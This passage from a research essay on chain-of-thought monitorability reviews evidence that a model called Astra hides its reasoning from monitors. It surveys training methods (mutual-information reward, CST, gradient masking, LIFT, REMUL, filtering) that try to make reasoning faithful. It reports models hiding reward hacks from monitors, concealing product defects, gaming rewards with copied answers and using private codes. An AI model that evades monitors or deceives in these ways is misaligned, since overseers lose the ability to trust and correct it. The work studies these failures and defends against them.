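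Astra also had far more control over its reasoning. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these figures from the system card. Comparing traces of similar length makes sense because control usually falls as reasoning gets longer, but the problems may not have been equally hard. Astra reasons more briefly, so a problem on which it writes 1,000 tokens may be harder than one on which Sol writes the same amount.

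Monitorability also fell unevenly. On some tests, Astra's monitorability matched Sol's or was nearly perfect, and monitors that read only the model's actions worked better than on earlier models. The monitor OpenAI uses in practice reads both the actions and the chain of thought.

OpenAI attributes the change to greater capability. It says it put no direct pressure on the chain of thought and is confident that the architecture wasn't responsible. Others doubt this because Astra uses recurrent depth, which passes the model's internal state through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This lets a model take more consecutive steps without writing. OpenAI's lifecycle study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

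*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth but argues that capability alone can't explain such a large change. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. Based on Astra's general ability, the article puts the expected figure at 5 to 9 minutes. The institute warned that its estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The article also suggests that recent pretraining data may contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought, from which a model could learn that someone reads its reasoning.

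The Astra results are compatible with training on mismatched data, which would be expected to make the model's reasoning shorter and less necessary. They are also compatible with better pretraining, recurrent depth and a length penalty during RL, and they give no particular reason to prefer mismatched data as the explanation.

### Separating the causes

If monitorability falls by 20 points between two models that differ in training data, architecture and scale, the comparison shows only the combined effect of those differences. The data could account for all 20 points or only 5. It could even have raised monitorability by 5 points while the other changes lowered it by 25. Comparing more models doesn't help much if each new one is larger, has a newer design and was trained on more model-generated text.

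The effects of data, scale and architecture may also interact. Mismatched pairs could do serious damage to a model that can answer directly but little to one that can't, and whether a model can answer directly depends partly on its scale and architecture. In that case, no single share of the fall in monitorability can be attributed to the data, because most of the damage to the stronger model might be prevented either by removing the mismatched pairs from its training or by keeping them and using the older architecture.

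OpenAI found that accidental grading did not clearly reduce monitorability, but some other change in training could have offset a small loss from the grading. Google's small run is more informative because it can be compared with a similar run without the exposure. Measuring the effect of mismatched data requires the same kind of controlled comparison.

Current disclosure rules and proposals mostly concern the finished model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to report four indicators: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reports all four. OpenAI has added results from its monitorability tests to the system cards of several older models, going back to o3, which makes trends easier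 to follow. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give regulators a report with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

A developer could meet all of these requirements without revealing anything about the pairs it trained on. To judge whether mismatched data contributed to a change, outsiders would need to know how often the reasoning in the SFT data leads to a different answer from the one given, how often whoever wrote the reasoning had already seen the answer, and what the filters removed. A developer could estimate the rate of open contradictions by taking a random sample, giving a second model only the problem and the reasoning, and comparing its answer with the one in the data. This check would miss the rationalised answers that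 Dhoot found after DPO, so the developer would also need to record how it produced each trace.

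## Training that ties the answer back to the reasoning

Some kinds of training may loosen the link between a model's reasoning and its answers, and in 2026 several groups tried to tighten it with different training. Success would show that the link depends on training, but not that training on mismatched pairs weakens it, because the new training could strengthen the link whatever had weakened it. The main experiments started from ordinary models or from models that other kinds of training had made harder to monitor.

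### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues proved that reasoning can help a monitor only if it shares information with the model's output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they use this shared information as a reward. The method uses only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need correct answers, examples of misbehaviour or a monitor.

The model first attempts each problem several times, which gives a set of reasoning traces C₁, C₂ and so on, each with its output A₁, A₂ and so on. The method then calculates how likely the model is to produce each output after its own reasoning, and how likely on average after the reasoning from all the attempts:

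reward for attempt i = (1 / length of Aᵢ) × [log p(Aᵢ | X, Cᵢ) − log average over k of p(Aᵢ | X, Cₖ)]

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the pen problem. Two reach £8, and two reach £6 because of a multiplication error. If the model relies on its reasoning, it might give £8 a probability of 0.9 after the sound reasoning and 0.1 after the faulty reasoning, an average of 0.5. If the answer is treated as one token, an attempt that answers £8 after sound reasoning gets a reward of log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. By the same calculation, an attempt that answers £6 after faulty reasoning gets the same reward, since the reward does not depend on correctness. A decoupled model gives £8 the same probability after all four attempts' reasoning, so its reward is log 1 = 0.

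A model that relies on its reasoning but answers £8 every time also receives about zero reward, because every trace predicts that answer equally well. The reward therefore works best on tasks where attempts usually differ, such as writing programs or long explanations.

Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces rather than on improving the best ones. They also limit how far the model's outputs after a given prompt and trace may drift from the starting model's, as measured by the χ² divergence. Without this limit, a model could raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases new private meanings. The reward adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and the limit adjusts only those of the output tokens.

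The method mostly changes the reasoning a model writes and leaves alone how the model gets from that reasoning to an answer. It can therefore help after mismatched training only if the model still responds to some kinds of reasoning. If training on swapped traces had made the model's answers completely independent of its reasoning, every trace would predict those answers equally well, every reward would be zero, and the method would have nothing to reinforce.

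### Three degraded models

The first model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Anwar and colleagues trained it on science questions with a length penalty, which taught it to keep its reasoning short, and then applied their method. Another model scored each trace on how readable it was and how much of the necessary reasoning it contained. On the GPQA science questions, the method recovered 56% of the loss in this score while keeping 80% of the saving in tokens. It recovered 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. A reward for longer reasoning was competitive with the method here, so some of the recovery may come from writing more.

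The second was the coding model that hid its hacks from a monitor. The table compares versions of the method with the starting model and with a model rewarded for length, whose traces were about as long as those from the full method.

| Further training | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught by the monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
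| No focus on the least informative traces | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on the outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Length clearly doesn't explain this result. Anwar and colleagues prefer the full method because it gives few false alarms and the most correct programs. The choice is less obvious on monitorability alone, because g-mean² calculated from these averages is about 0.36 for the full method and 0.44 for the version with no limit on outputs. However, most of that version's programs failed even the visible tests.

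With the full method, hacks that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of all programs to 17%, mostly because the model hacked less. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, where the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour, as opposed to revelation, where it keeps the behaviour but becomes open about it. To find the source of the improvement, they had the old and new versions of the model write code from each other's reasoning. Even the old model wrote correct code when given the new reasoning, while changing which version wrote the code from the same reasoning made little difference. The old model could therefore still follow good reasoning, but seldom produced any. A model trained on swapped traces might have lost the ability to follow it.

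The third model played a customer-support agent. It had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects, and then from further documents that a monitor was reading its reasoning. After training with the method, it explicitly denied defects in 25% of conversations about defective products, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%. The denials disappeared without the limit on outputs, so keeping outputs close to those of a deceptive starting model can evidently preserve some of the deception. A length reward also reduced denials, but mostly because the model refused to answer, and the monitor still caught only 39% of the remaining denials.

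Anwar and colleagues summarise these experiments as recovering "most or all" of the lost monitorability. That fits the support agent well but overstates how much the compressed model recovered, especially on AIME.

### Models with nothing to repair

The same method also worked on models that nobody had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor then read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose from 64% to 75% on one set, from 68% to 73% on another and from 65% to 70% on the third. The reasoning also became slightly shorter.

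Anwar and colleagues cut the reasoning short to test how much it influenced the reply. They found no increase in its influence on these three sets, although they had found one in the coding and customer-support models. But the reasoning less often contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then didn't carry out. Monitorability therefore rose without a measured rise in the model's reliance on its reasoning, the opposite of the case in which a model stops using its reasoning and becomes harder to monitor.

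Another test measured how often traces contained a stretch of reasoning that shifted the probability of the final answer. The share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 15% to 18% on ethical questions and from 42% to as much as 46% on GPQA. Both gains are smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and longer traces have more chances to contain such a stretch, so this is weak evidence that the method makes undegraded models rely more on their reasoning.

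### Gaming the reward

The obvious way to game the reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. In their earlier information-theory work, Anwar and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with the reward. Among copies given an ordinary prompt, 4% of traces stated the answer at least twice. Among copies told that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% did. In one trace, the model noted that a matching answer "yields high MI" (mutual information). But a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, and the traces still contained most of the reasoning needed for the answer.

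Copying the answer into the reasoning is a smaller problem than it first appears, at least for current models. It earns little reward if the other attempts reach the same answer, since their traces predict it too. In the later experiments, deleting copied answers from the reasoning also hardly changed the monitoring results.

Hidden codes are harder to rule out. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace in a code that only the model can read scores as highly as one in plain English. In a draft of the information-theory work, Anwar and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that the reward can encourage such codes, and they suggest using another model's probabilities instead. The later limit on outputs discourages the model from inventing new codes, but it does not stop the model from using a code that the starting model already has.

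The draft also shows that strong and weak limits can have opposite effects. Qwen3-32B originally mentioned that it might be in an evaluation 12% of the time on a set of prompts, half of which contained clues that the scenario was artificial. Training with a strong limit raised this to 28%, but training with a weak one lowered it to 7%. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from the model suspecting an evaluation more often or from it mentioning its suspicions more often.

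### Predicting answers to altered questions

Mutual information rewards a trace for predicting the output that follows it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a trace for showing what the model would have done if the question had been different. Their method, CST, works in rounds:

1. The researchers add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer key. The model answers the question with and without the cue.
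2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites its own reasoning to say that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
4. The researchers train the model to produce the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning.

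The training loss for a pair of examples is roughly

loss = −R log p(C⁺, A⁺ | X) − 0.4 R log[1 − p(C⁻, A⁻ | X)]

where the plus signs mark the faithful example and the minus signs the unfaithful one. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer.

In one example, a user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted the opinion in its reasoning and answered no, but never said that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it was just as deferential, but a reader could tell, because it argued that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then answered no.

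After training, the simulator caught 87% of influenced answers on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts mostly report G-mean, the square root of the g-mean² score that Guan and colleagues use. It rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Asking the model for faithful reasoning helped much less, even when the prompt described the test.

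Rewriting was also about five times as efficient as RL alone, in which the model wrote eight traces per question and learned from whether each one passed the simulator's test. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while RL took more than ten. On cues absent from training, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off around 67%. RL also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting kept it about the same length.

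CST worked much less well on cues against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The cues against an answer still changed 18% of the model's answers, so it seems to have learned to disclose one kind of influence but not influences in general. When Hase and Potts used more varied changes to the questions, such as swapping "most" for "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, that improvement came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning.

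The rewritten traces are also rationales written from a known answer, since the rewriter knows that the cue changed the answer and composes reasoning to fit. But they are meant to disclose where the answer came from, which the rationales in the backward-rationale experiments usually hid. A rationale's effect on monitoring therefore depends on more than how it was written.

CST also has little to do with whether the answer relies on the reasoning. Like the model that openly copied the answer key, the model in the donut example might well give the same answer if someone deleted its admission.

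### Restricting the direct route

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tackles reliance more directly. Its methods leave the rewards in RL alone and change how the model learns from them, so that an update does less to strengthen the route from the prompt straight to the answer. The researchers tested four versions:

- **Update mask:** during the update, the answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt, so the model has to learn to predict them from the reasoning.
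- **Gradient mask:** the model can use the prompt as normal, but the update does not reinforce the attention links from the answer to the prompt.
- **CoT gradient:** only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights.
- **FACT:** the method disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a damaging direction, and the model learns to cope with the disturbance.

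In the first test, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT gradient also helped it solve more of the problems where the guess was wrong.

The researchers then changed the guess in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared how far each change moved the answer. With ordinary RL, the prompt increasingly had more influence than the reasoning. With CoT gradient and the two masks, the reasoning had about as much influence as the prompt, or more. FACT helped less consistently. In this experiment, reliance on the reasoning and openness about the guess rose together.

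The second experiment gave models faulty code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. All versions soon passed nearly every visible test but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because many of their programs were lookup tables of the expected answers. After ordinary RL, the reasoning almost never revealed this. Gradient mask did no better, but the other three methods made the reasoning reveal it much more often. They did not stop the hacking, so a developer would still need a monitor to act on what the reasoning revealed.

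In the third test, which is the most relevant to ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics without hints and then faced wrong hints in testing. CoT gradient matched ordinary RL in accuracy on problems without hints, and both versions followed wrong hints about equally often. The model trained with ordinary RL mentioned the hints less often as training went on, while the one trained with CoT gradient mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 90% of the cases where it followed it. The two masks needed too much compute to run at this scale, because the compute they need grows with the square of the text length.

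Preventing the answer tokens from attending to the prompt does not guarantee that the answer depends on the written reasoning. As the model processes each reasoning token, it builds up an internal state that can hold information from the prompt, and the answer tokens can still attend to that state. A model could in principle pass the answer along this way while writing unrelated reasoning.

In one of the paper's tests, the model that was more open about using hints also seemed to rely less on its reasoning. On questions where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89% of the time, compared with 54% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less. The researchers conclude that blocking access is an unreliable measure of how necessary the reasoning is to the answer. Another possibility is that Qwen did depend less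 on its reasoning, which would fit the finding by Xiong and colleagues that more monitorable models often attend less from the answer to the reasoning.

### Altered reasoning and other readers

LIFT trains a model on altered reasoning together with the answer that follows from it. In the pen problem, the altered reasoning might be "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6", with £6 as the answer. This is nearly the reverse of training on wrong steps with a right answer. The prompt alone would lead the model to £8, so it can predict £6 only by reading the reasoning. By the loss argument, such examples should strengthen the model's reliance on its reasoning even on easy problems, where ordinary correct examples do little to encourage it.

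The model may also learn to multiply badly. Applying the loss only to the answer would avoid training it to write the false step. But a model that follows every step will also follow its own mistakes. When the reasoning is wrong, relying on it somewhat less is useful, because the model may recover by checking the steps against the prompt.

REMUL rewards a model for reasoning that other models can follow to an answer. This gives it an advantage over a reward based on the model's own probabilities, because other models couldn't follow reasoning written in a private code. However, REMUL doesn't ensure that the model used the reasoning to reach its answer. A model can take £8 from an answer key and still write a trace that leads other models to £8.

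### What each method optimises

| Method | What training favours | Closest property | How the reasoning could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Reasoning that predicts the model's own output | Reliance, as a means to monitorability | Copied answers or private codes |
| CST | Reasoning that predicts answers to altered questions | Faithfulness | Stock admissions that cover only familiar influences |
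| Information-flow training | Learning through the reasoning instead of directly from the prompt | Reliance | Information carried in internal states |
| LIFT | Answers that follow from altered steps | Reliance | Sound use of text that leaves out why the model wrote it |
| REMUL | Reasoning that leads other models to an answer | Monitorability | A persuasive route that the model did not take |

CST penalises false admissions as well as missing ones, so a model can't easily score well by admitting to every influence. Its weakness is that a monitor may be looking for an influence that no training question contained. Mutual information doesn't need a list of influences, but much of the information it adds may have nothing to do with misbehaviour.

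None of the losses in accuracy looks large enough to rule out these methods. CST usually lost one or two points, which Hase and Potts think a reward for correct answers would recover. The later mutual-information method raised the compressed model's AIME score from 59% to 64%, still far below the 78% it scored before compression. Results from the earlier gaming test were less clear. With an ordinary prompt, training on the mutual-information reward gave 82% accuracy and training on correct answers gave 91%, but the copies that knew how the reward worked scored 90% and 91%, respectively. The mutual-information method also takes extra computation because it has to score every output after every trace in its group, which means 64 scores for a problem with 8 attempts.

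### Filtering the data instead

A developer worried about mismatched pairs could remove them from the training data. A filter like Qwen3's, which excludes reasoning inconsistent with the answer, takes one pass over the data and leaves the training method unchanged. It removes the incentive to ignore the reasoning before training starts. It also gives the model no score to exploit and doesn't reward it for looking transparent.

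However, filtering can only choose among existing examples. With Hase and Potts's more varied questions, about 75% of first attempts typically had faithful reasoning. Taking the best of eight attempts raised this to 85%, and rewriting half of the rest raised it to 92.5%. A filter would discard the questions on which every attempt failed, and these may be the ones where the model most needs to learn. Hase and Potts's RL version is the closest of these experiments to filtering, since it learns by selecting among the model's own traces. It was slower and generalised less well than rewriting, but it also learned from the rejected traces, so it does not test filtering alone.

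A consistency filter would also keep traces like those OLMo-3 produced after DPO, such as one that distorts the arithmetic to reach the hinted answer of £6. CST could catch this one if the model would have answered £8 without the hint. Mutual information might not, because the distorted arithmetic still predicts the answer well.

Filtering is the sensible first step for SFT data with open contradictions, because it takes little work and addresses the cause. The other methods are better suited to problems that arise later, such as shortcuts learned in RL, or to a model whose training data nobody can change. For a model already trained on mismatched pairs, the choice of method probably depends on how decoupled its answers are from its reasoning. If its answers still follow good reasoning when given some, mutual-information training could lead it to write more good reasoning. If its answers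 don't depend on what it writes, it would need training that changes how it uses the text, such as LIFT or information-flow training. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by giving the model sound reasoning for problems it can't solve directly and checking whether its answers improve.
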